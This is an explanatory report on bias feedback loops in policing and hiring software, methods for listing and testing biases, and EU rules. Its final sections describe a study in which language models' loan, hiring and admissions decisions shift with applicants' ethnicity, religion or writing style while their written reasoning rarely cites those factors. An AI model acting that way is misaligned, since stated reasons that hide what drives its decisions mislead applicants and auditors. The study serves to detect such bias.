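When patrols find crime at different rates in two districts, the records eventually favour one district completely. If patrols find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, and half of the patrols go to B, then 52.4 percent of new records come from B (0.11/0.21). Once B gets 90 percent of patrols, 90.8 percent of new records come from there. B's share of new records is always higher than its current share of patrols, so it keeps getting more patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols, although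 it has only 52.4 percent of the crime.

That result describes the very long run. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, B would typically have about 61 percent of patrols after 10,000 records and 70 percent after a million. Discarding records speeds up the loop greatly. If the police kept only 100 records, deleting one at random whenever they added another, B's share would typically reach 99 percent after about 5,000 new records. Real software often discards old data because recent crimes are better predictors.

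Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most past records had 609 and 379, and the estimates implied that the first should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. When each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, the first district ended up with all the balls.

Police also record crimes that residents report, and these records do not depend directly on where patrols go. If reported crimes and crimes found by patrols count equally, B would settle at 53.6 percent of patrols in the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, close to the correct 52.4. In the Oakland example, the first district would settle at about 60 percent. Reports therefore weaken the loop considerably but do not remove it. This calculation assumes that residents are equally likely to report crime everywhere, which is unlikely if people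 in one district distrust the police.

The urn is much simpler than real software. The researchers also simulated a year of patrols using PredPol, a commercial system trained on the latest 180 days of records. Its predictions varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the correct shares. PredPol seemed prone to runaway feedback even when many of the records were residents' reports.

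### Weighting each record by the chance of collecting it

The correction comes from survey research, which gives more weight to people who had a smaller chance of being sampled. Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, but A gets 90 percent of patrols and B gets 10 percent. Over 1,000 days, patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the district's chance of a patrol gives 100 for both (90/0.9 and 10/0.1), which matches their equal crime rates.

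Ensign and colleagues used a version that discards records instead of weighting them. The police ignore 90 percent of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B, which leaves about 9 records from each. The method led to the correct shares when applied to the urn. With PredPol, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. The method needs no access to the software's internal workings, because it only changes the input data.

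The method gives a less precise estimate for B than for A. Chance alone would typically move the count of 10 in B up or down by 3, and dividing by 0.1 turns this into an error of 30, compared with 10 for A. The method cannot estimate crime in a district that patrols never visit, because there are no records to weight. It also does not remove any bias in what officers look for once they arrive, so if they stop more people in B than in A, B will still seem to have more crime.

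An employer has the same problem as the police, because it sees how well people work only if it hires them. It could interview a random 1 in 20 of the people it would otherwise reject, hire those who do well, and give each of them 20 times the usual weight when it retrains the screener. This would require extra interviews, but it would show how often the screener rejects good applicants from each group.

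### Models trained on model output

A language model's output ends up on web pages, in application letters and in the ratings that developers use to train other models. Whether this strengthens a bias depends partly on how each model uses its data.

Glickman and Sharot's classifier gives some evidence about one step of this process. They trained it on several sets of labels that all leaned towards "sad" by 3 percentage points but differed in accuracy.

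| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Lean in labels | Lean in classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last row is the easiest to explain. If labels are random but 53 percent of them are "sad", the pictures don't help to predict the label, and a classifier will be right most often if it always answers "sad", which exaggerates the slight lean in the labels. When labels are accurate, the pictures are a better guide and the lean adds little. A language model that always gave its most probable answer could exaggerate a lean in the same way, whereas one that varied its answers in proportion to their probabilities would roughly preserve it.

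To see what happens over several generations, let *h* be the lean in fresh human data, *k* the factor by which training multiplies a lean, and *m* the share of each new training set that comes from the previous model. If the lean in one training set is *b*, the lean in the next is

(1 − *m*) × *h* + *m* × *k* × *b*

When *m* × *k* is less than 1, the lean settles at (1 − *m*)*h*/(1 − *mk*). When *m* × *k* is greater than 1, the lean grows until it reaches its maximum. The table uses a human lean (*h*) of 3 points and a *k* of 1.5.

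| Share of training data from the previous model | Where the lean in the data settles |
|---|---|
| None | 3 points |
| 20% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 6 points |
| 60% | 12 points |
| 80% | Grows to the maximum |

This is a simplified model, and *k* may change between generations. *k* was about 5 for the classifier trained on people's answers, so the lean would grow without levelling off if model output made up more than a fifth of the data. With accurate labels, *k* was 1, so mixing in model output would not increase the lean.

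Hiring could produce a feedback loop. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that screening models can prefer applications written by certain models. If an employer used the shortlisted letters as examples of good applications, the next screener would learn that preference from data that looked like human decisions.

### When loops fade

A feedback loop fades or stays small if enough of the data comes from outside it. Such data includes residents' reports for patrols, interviews with randomly chosen applicants for hiring, and new human writing for language models. The outside data must also be free of the same bias. Asking recruiters for fresh ratings would not help much if they had spent a year learning from the screener's scores.

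Accurate labels also help, because a model trained on them is less likely to rely on a bias. Discarding old data quickly increases bias if the new data come mostly from the feedback loop, but reduces it if an old bias has ended and the new data are sound. When the data include residents' reports, small differences between districts also do little harm, as the example of 53.6 against 52.4 percent showed. Ensign and colleagues point out that this kind of software is most useful when crime rates differ, which is also when feedback distorts its predictions more.

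For people, evidence that does not come from the system serves the same purpose as outside data. In the experiment with faces, participants who worked alone answered "sad" 57 percent of the time in their first block and 52 percent in later ones. Their bias decreased with practice, while it grew among participants who kept seeing the classifier's answers.

### Many employers, one model

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to others, but if they use the same screening software, it may repeat the mistake. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

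*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from another vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each job, a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended them or did not. Employers typically rejected anyone it did not recommend.

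Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. Among those who applied for ten, the figure was 4 percent. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if each decision were independent, roughly 3 percent of people would be rejected for all four jobs and 1 in 6,000 for all ten. The actual rates were higher partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at every employer they applied to in that time.

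Independent decisions are a demanding comparison, however, because some people are better suited to most jobs, and employers would agree about them even if they had never shared any software. Bommasani and colleagues answer this with data from an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, where rejections were no more clustered than chance would predict. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the clustering came from using one vendor.

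The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But when they simulated applications to a realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The same records show how pooling many employers can hide a bias against a group. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look for a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias. But in about 11 percent of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

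Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a model shuts more people out. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 go without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. When they do share one, the candidate ranked second by one employer may be the best still available to the next. Sharing a model changes who is left out, but it does not always make the exclusion of a whole group more likely. If every available model ranks some group last, using a single model guarantees that a group is excluded. If no model does that, a single shared ranking cannot exclude a whole group, but a mix of rankings still might by chance.

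This argument depends on employers filling every job by working down a ranking. The pymetrics models used a fixed cut-off, so a person below it stayed below it no matter how many others had found work. If employers had too few recommended applicants, they might lower the cut-off, and Hedden and Raghavan's point would then hold again. Even then, one shared mistake could keep a capable applicant out of work, and the total number of people without jobs does not measure that harm.

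Hedden and Raghavan find two other objections to using a single model more convincing. First, several different models can correct one another's mistakes, as independent judges can, and a single model lacks this check. Second, a single model tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so employers learn little about the rest. This second problem resembles the one with the patrols. The pymetrics models learned from current employees what a good applicant looked like. If people hired on the models' recommendations later served as examples for new models, an unusual but capable applicant would find it harder to get hired with each new model.

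A vendor could combine several models into one, which in theory would perform at least as well as having employers use them separately, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. They also see an advantage in employers sharing one model, because an auditor has only that model to examine, and correcting it corrects the decisions of every employer that uses it.

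## How developers can list possible biases before release

Many of the biases described so far have already appeared in other systems, so a company building a hiring screener can check for them before release. It can use a checklist, like the one for hospital models mentioned earlier, which contains the same questions for every system. It can also write an impact assessment, which describes one system, the people it will affect and the ways it could harm them. Either can leave out problems in the company's own routines. For example, a general checklist for hiring software wouldn't mention a manager who reads the last applications late on a Friday and rejects most of them.

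### Fairness Hazard Analysis

Safety engineers use a preliminary hazard analysis to look for problems while a design is still rough. They list the conditions that could lead to an accident, judge how severe and how likely each one is, and plan controls. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to unfair treatment. A fairness hazard is a condition in a process that could lead to unfair treatment if nobody addresses it. It may lie in software, a rule, a habit or somebody's judgement.

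The analysis has four steps:

1. Model the process. The team draws a diagram of every activity and decision, showing who or what carries it out and what information passes between them.
2. Look for hazards. The team goes through each step, person, decision and handover and asks how it could treat somebody unfairly. Published lists of the causes of bias serve as prompts.
3. Assess each hazard. The team writes down the possible consequences, traces them to the next decision they could affect, and rates the hazard's impact and likelihood.
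4. Plan controls. For each hazard, the team changes the process to prevent, detect or make up for the unfairness, for instance by adding an independent reviewer.

People who know the process should list possible biases together with experts on bias, and update the list when the process changes. The company can trace each bias to the next decision it would affect to find the latest point at which it can correct the problem before it spreads. For example, if raters mark women down, a hiring screener learns from those ratings, and the next decision affected is the shortlist.

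Broccia and colleagues combine the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

A hazard is "systemic" if it is part of the process's rules or structure, so it will recur until somebody changes them. This scheme ranks a moderate unfairness written into the rules above a critical one that rarely happens. A company's lawyers might prefer the opposite order, since one serious case can be enough for a lawsuit.

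Three analysts first tried the method on an invented hiring process. In it, a program extracts facts from résumés and job descriptions, an AI system ranks the applicants, a recruiter accepts or overrides the ranking, and another component records every decision. The analysts found eight hazards, including past inequalities reflected in résumés, incomplete records of unusual careers, unbalanced training data, recruiters who rely too much on the ranking, and recruiters who judge by stereotype.

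Twelve academics then discussed the method in two focus groups of about two hours each. They found it clear and liked that it covered the whole process instead of only the AI. They also wanted better guidance on the ratings, and one asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" The participants watched a presentation of the analysis instead of doing one themselves, so their approval is evidence that the method is easy to follow, but little evidence of how many hazards it finds.

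### Two real recruitment processes

Broccia and colleagues next applied the method to a manufacturer in Belgium with about 2,000 staff and a school of a Swiss university with about 150. They interviewed the manufacturer's personnel director and two personnel specialists at the school, drew a diagram of each recruitment process, and asked the interviewees to correct the diagrams. Two analysts then marked hazards on separate printed copies before comparing their findings.

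| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Activities and decision points in the diagram | 45 | 70 |
| Share of process elements affected by a hazard | about 27% | about 17% |
| Hazards listed | 15 | 14 |
| Hazards both analysts found | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards only one analyst found | 8 | 8 |

The school's lower percentage does not show that it hires more fairly. If the percentages refer to the activities and decision points in the diagrams, each amounts to about 12 of them, and the school's is lower because its diagram has more in total.

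Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI. At the manufacturer, managers could give a job to an internal candidate without comparing them with outside candidates, or write a job description to fit someone they already had in mind. In both organisations, people assessed later could be at a disadvantage because the reviewers were tired. A developer who examined only the screener would miss these hazards, even though a model trained on past hires would learn from such decisions.

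A less obvious AI hazard came from using a language model to write the school's interview questions. Applicants who practised with the same model might find the questions familiar. The analysts suggested using several models and revising the questions regularly.

The organisations' staff accepted most of the hazards but corrected some. For example, the analysts had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that recruitment followed the rules. A personnel specialist replied that she was in charge of the whole process for professorships, and that sloppy recruitment would not get the necessary signatures. The school's staff also mentioned a hazard the analysts had missed, which arose in informal or exceptional cases that never entered the official process.

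The manufacturer's director thought it "super realistic" that a résumé's layout could sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as a remedy because it seemed too impersonal for the company. Automatically extracting the same facts from every résumé might serve the same purpose without asking applicants to fill in a form.

The researchers did not implement any of their proposed controls, so there is no evidence yet that the analysis makes hiring fairer. It did lead staff to reconsider their routines, and they noticed that some of these already protected applicants, though nobody had thought of them as safeguards.

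### Asking who would be harmed

A small team may not think of all the consequences of a bias. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, describe a way to collect more opinions early in a project. A language model proposes a list of people and organisations that the planned system could affect, and the researchers choose from it. For a hiring system, they kept applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company.

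One method uses short scenarios, written with ChatGPT-4, for each of five kinds of bias. In one scenario, a program that screens résumés for a sales job has learned from past employees, most of them men from elite universities. It often rejects women and people from small towns who have the right skills. Readers imagine themselves in a particular role and choose up to two harms from a list. Their answers fill a matrix with a column for each bias and a row for each affected party. Each cell lists the harms that at least half of the readers chose, or the most common ones if none reached half.

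The readers were 251 students at two European universities who had attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias. Most studied science or technology. Each judged two scenarios, about either hiring or medical diagnosis, and ChatGPT-4 judged all the scenarios. The table shows the most common answers for hiring. Here, algorithmic bias means the model is too simple for its task, and deployment bias means people use it in a way its makers did not plan.

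| Affected party | Representation bias | Measurement bias | Algorithmic bias | Evaluation bias | Deployment bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Lost opportunity (58%) | Lost opportunity (72%) | Lost service or benefit (47%) | Lost opportunity (72%) | Lost opportunity (44%) |
| Marginalised applicants | Stereotyping (47%) | Demeaning the group (50%) | Demeaning the group (47%) | Treating social categories as fixed (56%) | Three harms tied (33%) |
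| Developer | Three harms tied (41%) | Lost opportunity (44%) | Lost opportunity (44%) | Extra work (47%) | Loss of control (56%) |
| Company | Lost opportunity (68%) | Two harms tied (57%) | Lost opportunity (94%) | Lost opportunity (61%) | Lost opportunity (53%) |

The applicants' row is unsurprising because the published hiring scenarios already mention that the system rejects qualified people. The other rows may be more useful to a team that has thought only about applicants. The company also loses when its screener rejects good candidates, so developers have a commercial argument for fixing the bias.

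The numbers are weak evidence. Each cell for hiring is based on 14 to 19 answers. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the pattern of harms differed between the five biases. None of the four tests for hiring was significant at the usual 5 percent level, although three were at the 10 percent level. The clearest result was for diagnosis, where the harms to groups of patients did differ by bias. For measurement bias, 63 percent of readers thought the system would deny patients the chance to define their own identity.

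The researchers also highlighted 23 links between a particular bias and a particular harm, out of 205 combinations in the groups that passed the looser test. If there were no real links, chance alone would still have produced about 10. One highlighted link, between unrepresentative data and "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer of a hiring system, comes from the answers of two of 17 readers. A team can reasonably use such answers as suggestions to investigate, but shouldn't use the percentages to estimate how likely a harm is.

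### Checking a list against published evidence

A team that has listed a risk may want to know whether anyone has seen it happen. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a description of a planned use and one of 24 types of risk from a list compiled at MIT. The program forms a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a résumé screener" and splits it into smaller claims about parts of the use. It then searches the web for evidence on each smaller claim and counts the risk as relevant if the evidence supports more than half of these claims.

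The test used 200 real incidents and 120 harmless pairings, invented by ChatGPT, of a use with an unrelated risk. LITMUS correctly flagged 196 of the real risks but also flagged 33 of the unrelated ones. An ordinary language model did about as well, flagging 199 real risks and 32 unrelated ones. When the claim stated that the risk did not apply, the ordinary model wrongly flagged a risk in 55 of the harmless pairings and LITMUS in only 11, though LITMUS then missed 23 real risks. The main advantage of LITMUS is that people can check its sources, whereas fewer than a fifth of the ordinary model's citations were correct in every detail.

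The search can still mislead. The property company Zillow closed its house-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. Given an anonymous description of that system, LITMUS found articles about accurate models of house prices and ruled out poor performance as a risk. It also treats a lack of evidence as a "no", so it would reject a kind of bias that nobody had yet written about. Tirupathi and colleagues do not claim that it produces a complete list. A team building a screener also could not work out from a category as broad as "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" whether to examine the labels, the cut-off or the recruiters. LITMUS is better suited to finding support for an entry that somebody has already written.

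### What standards and laws ask for

NIST's Special Publication 1270, published in 2022, is voluntary guidance on finding and managing bias in AI, with advice on datasets, testing and human factors. It recommends that developers look for three kinds of bias: systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical and computational bias in data and models, and human bias in the people who build or use a system. According to the publication, a team that concentrates on data and models will miss systemic and human bias.

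Under IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, developers keep a "bias profile", a record of what they considered and decided about bias throughout a system's life. They identify who could influence the system or be affected by it, check whether the data represent those people, assess the risks, and watch for changes after release. They should also state the limits within which the system works and help users avoid misreading its output. For example, a vendor that followed this advice would have to say which jobs and countries its software for screening job applicants was meant for.

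The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include most software that screens job applicants. The main duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it. The table summarises three articles of the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Article | What the provider must address | Where it matters in a screener |
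|---|---|---|
| 10, on data | Biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination; gaps in the data; data that do not suit the people or places the system is for | Target, data and labels |
| 14, on human oversight | People's tendency to rely too much on the output | The recruiters' screen and training |
| 15, on accuracy and robustness | Too little accuracy for the intended use; biased outputs that influence later inputs, if the system keeps learning | Testing and updates |

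These duties cover many of the biases in earlier sections, but Article 10 does not specify which statistical measure of fairness a provider should use. It may also leave out some biases that a company would want to fix. If a screener undervalued graduates of small universities, the company would lose good applicants even if no law protected those graduates.

The Act was amended in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, its rules for high-risk systems in employment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The technical standards are also late. A provider that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the matching duties, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. So a company building a screener now has to work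 from the Act's general wording.

The amendments also make some tests easier. Comparing error rates by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects as a special category, like data on health and religion. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, because they can cause bias too. They may use the data only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are already in force, so an employer does not have to wait until December 2027 to run such a test.

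The Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who will be affected, how those people could be harmed, and what will happen if they are. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, but the same questions would suit a screener just as well.

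### A list for the hiring screener

The list below combines hazards from the two real organisations with biases from earlier sections. It applies to a company that builds the screener for its own use. If the company bought the screener instead, the vendor would be responsible for the rows on data, training and testing.

| Stage | Possible bias | Who could be harmed | Test before release | Person responsible |
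|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job description | It asks for things the job does not need | Suitable people who never apply | An outsider asks for a reason for each requirement | Hiring manager |
| Target | "Stayed a year" partly measures a short commute | Good workers who live far away | Compare the label with work samples, by group | Project lead |
| Data | Few past applicants came from smaller universities | Their graduates | Add examples and see whether errors fall | Data lead |
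| Labels | Raters mark women down | Women | Have raters score the same applications under different names | Head of recruitment |
| Inputs | Career breaks stand in for sex | Women, and men who took breaks | Add a break to otherwise identical résumés | Data lead |
| Training | Shrinking the model discards rare patterns | Applicants from the armed forces | Compare the full and smaller models for each group | Lead engineer |
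| Testing | Test cases come only from head office | Applicants to other branches | Count test cases by branch and group | Test lead |
| Cut-off | It rejects more suitable people from one group | That group | Compare error rates at several cut-offs | Personnel director |
| Instructions | A company description and a "top 10 percent" rule combine badly | Any group the model marks down | Change the names, using the full instructions | Head of recruitment |
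| AI-written résumés | The screener prefers its own model's style | People who write their own or use another model | Have several models rewrite the same résumés | Test lead |
| Human review | Recruiters rescue men more often than women | Women | Plant wrong scores in a practice exercise | Head of recruitment |
| Updating | New data cover only the people hired | Good applicants the screener rejected | Plan interviews for a random few below the cut-off | Project lead |

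Each row needs more detail before anyone can act on it. To test the labels, the company could ask 40 recruiters to rate the same 50 applications out of 10, with a man's or a woman's name assigned at random each time. That gives about 1,000 ratings for men's names and 1,000 for women's. If ratings typically vary by 2 points, the measured gap will usually be within 0.2 points of the true one, so a half-point penalty would be easy to detect. The company might judge this hazard to be likely and its impact high, which makes the risk high. It could then correct the ratings or replace them with work samples, and test the screener again.

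The team should also decide in advance what result would delay the release, because a gap of 4 percentage points can look acceptable to people who have already announced a launch date. If the team checks 12 possible biases for five groups each, it makes 60 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent significance level about three would be false alarms even if the system had no bias. Repeating those tests on new data would help show which gaps are real.

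Naming one person for each row matters most where people could assume someone else is doing the work, such as when different departments have added to the same instructions. Some rows also need attention after release, because a practice exercise cannot fully predict how recruiters will behave in a busy month.

### Whether a list can be complete

Comparing the two analysts' results gives a rough estimate of how many hazards such a list misses. At the manufacturer, the first analyst found nine hazards and the second found 13, with seven in common, so the first found 54 percent of the second's hazards (7/13). If the first also found 54 percent of all the hazards, there were about 17 in total (9/0.54), and the joint list of 15 missed about two. The same calculation for the school, where the analysts found nine and 11 hazards with six in common, suggests that they missed two or three.

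Ecologists use this estimation method to work out how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold here. Both analysts knew the hazard analysis method well and worked from the same diagram, so they probably noticed the same obvious hazards and overlooked the same obscure ones. The true number missed is probably higher than the estimate. Even more analysts would have missed the school's informal cases if they had looked only at the official process.

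Prompts are similarly limited, because adding categories helps only with problems that somebody has already recognised. Broccia and colleagues started from eight published causes of unfairness in software, such as unrepresentative training data and developers' own assumptions, and found that these did not cover every hazard in the real organisations. A list with one bias per row can also miss biases that arise only in combination, as when a company description and a "top 10 percent" rule each seemed harmless alone but caused bias together. The 12 rows above form 66 pairs, too many for most teams to test, so they would have to choose the pairs most likely to cause bias or use the automated searches described in the next section.

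A company that deals only with the highest-rated hazards may also miss some because people rate the same hazard differently. One person might call recruiters' reliance on scores moderate and possible, making it a medium risk, while another calls it high and likely, making it a high risk. Broccia and colleagues did not test whether different teams would give similar ratings, but they avoided the problem in their own study by proposing a control for every hazard. A company with less time could at least have two people rate each hazard separately and discuss the largest differences.

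The choice of participants also matters. Personnel staff judged whether the hazards in both organisations were realistic, and no applicants took part. A director may know how interviews work but not that an online form times out before somebody using a screen reader can finish it. ECHO brings in more people, but a computer science student imagining being a marginalised applicant may not think of this problem either. The company could interview a few dozen rejected applicants. It could also interview people who started an application but gave up, since they never appear in its hiring records.

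Sometimes the client wants the bias. Fairness Hazard Analysis assigns no risk to a difference in treatment that the team considers intended and justified, and requires no control for it. One focus group participant mentioned an employer that deliberately prefers graduates of high-ranking universities. The manufacturer's director said an introvert is not qualified for a job that requires an extrovert. That may be true of some jobs, but an employer who wanted only young staff could similarly say a job requires "energy".

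The method requires the team to write down such a preference, which makes it easier for a colleague or a court to question later. A developer can also ask the client for evidence that, for example, extroverts sell more at that company, and have someone outside the project judge it. If the client refuses and the preference would exclude people illegally or without good reason, the developer should decline to build the system.

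## How to find biases that nobody listed

A team can only write a test for a bias that somebody has thought of. To find others, it has to test many possible influences on the system's decisions, check its results for many groups of people, or let outsiders examine it.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, an investigator submits two versions of an application that differ in one respect and compares the decisions. The method comes from field experiments on employers. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under typically white names and others under typically Black ones. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. The experiment mentioned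 earlier, with 83,000 invented applications, found a gap of 1.6 points.

In a paired test, a model with no stored memory can judge two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. If its decisions differ, the cause must be the name or randomness in the model's output. Field experiments with employers have to vary the résumés or compare different employers, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would become suspicious. A gap between real groups of applicants is weaker evidence of cause, because the groups may differ in many ways. A paired test also works when nobody knows who would do the job well, but it shows only the effect of changing the name. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, and race can affect a résumé in ways that a name swap leaves out.

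*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran this test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. These results are weak evidence of a general trend because only one model predates 2024, but they do show that an employer can't rely on an old result after switching models.

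### Edits that change too much

Names are easy to swap, but to test whether a screener prefers formal writing, researchers have to rewrite whole applications, and they usually have another language model do it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how this can mislead. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors without being asked, so the two-point difference cannot be attributed to the first letter alone.

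The remedy was to rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite had typing errors, so comparing them correctly showed that the first letter made no difference. The remedy works only if the rewriting model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions.

When a model rewrites a text to change one feature, it sometimes changes others too. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a model make résumés longer or shorter, and it added responsibilities to the long versions and cut achievements from the short ones. A preference for the long versions might therefore have been a reasonable preference for better-described candidates. When the model replaced an elite university with an ordinary college, it also often changed a bachelor's degree into a lower qualification.

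### A search that proposes its own tests

Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that chooses what to test as well as testing it. It looks for unverbalized biases, meaning factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons in its written reasoning. It has five steps:

1. Propose concepts. The program sorts the applications into 10 clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests concepts that might sway a decision, such as religion or tone. It does not see the tested model's answers.
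2. Edit both ways. For each concept, a model writes two versions of an application, one with more of the concept and one with less. Another model checks a sample of the pairs and discards the concept if too many pairs differ in other ways. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts.
3. Count flipped decisions. The tested model judges both versions and gives its reasons. A flip is a pair in which it accepts one version and rejects the other.
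4. Drop concepts the model cites. The program drops a concept if the model gives it as a reason in more than 30 percent of flips. It also drops concepts that the model often cites when judging unedited applications.
5. Correct for the number of tests. The remaining concepts have to pass a stricter statistical threshold than a single test would.

Reading the model's reasoning would not adequately replace this search. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with a correlation below 0.6 in most cases.

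### When flips are more than chance

Because many models' answers vary from run to run, some decisions flip even if an edit has no effect. Such flips should go each way equally often. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, therefore ignores the pairs that got the same decision and checks whether the flips are lopsided. If *b* pairs flip one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

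Suppose a company tests 1,000 pairs of applications, and the screener accepts only the formal version in 60 pairs and only the casual version in 25. Formal writing raises the acceptance rate by 3.5 percentage points, and the statistic is 35²/85, or 14.4. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 7,000 tests.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the company had compared 1,000 formal applications with 1,000 casual ones from different people, and the screener accepted about half of them, the measured gap would typically be off by 2.2 points, so a gap of 3.5 could easily be due to chance. With pairs, the typical error is about 0.9 points.

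A company that tests 50 concepts needs a stricter threshold, because a few would probably pass at the usual 5 percent level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which here gives 0.1 percent. The test statistic must then exceed 10.8 instead of 3.8.

| Flips towards formal | Flips towards casual | Gap | Statistic | Passes as a single test | Passes as one of 50 |
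|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 3.5 points | 14.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 15 | 1.5 points | 5.0 | Yes | No |

The smaller gap may still be real. If decisions kept flipping at the same rates, the company would need about 2,200 pairs for that gap to be significant after the correction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied the same correction for its 14 models, and two of the nine preferences for Black names were no longer significant.

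A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the concepts it flags. If ten of the 50 concepts each had a result that chance would produce at most 1 percent of the time, it would flag all ten, whereas Bonferroni might flag none. The procedure suits an early search, when the company can retest each flagged concept. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) adds a tolerance to the procedure, so that an audit flags only gaps larger than an amount chosen in advance. Without a tolerance, a very large test will flag gaps too small to matter.

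### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 12B and 27B sizes of Gemma 3. Each made decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. The search found 52 unverbalized biases, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, and by 3.4 on average. The table gives some examples.

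| Task | Model | Favoured version | Effect | Flips in which the model cited the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
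| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |

In the test of religion, the two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's affiliation. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. In a test of ethnicity, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model refused the loan, citing possible fraud, when the application described the janitor as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when it said African American.

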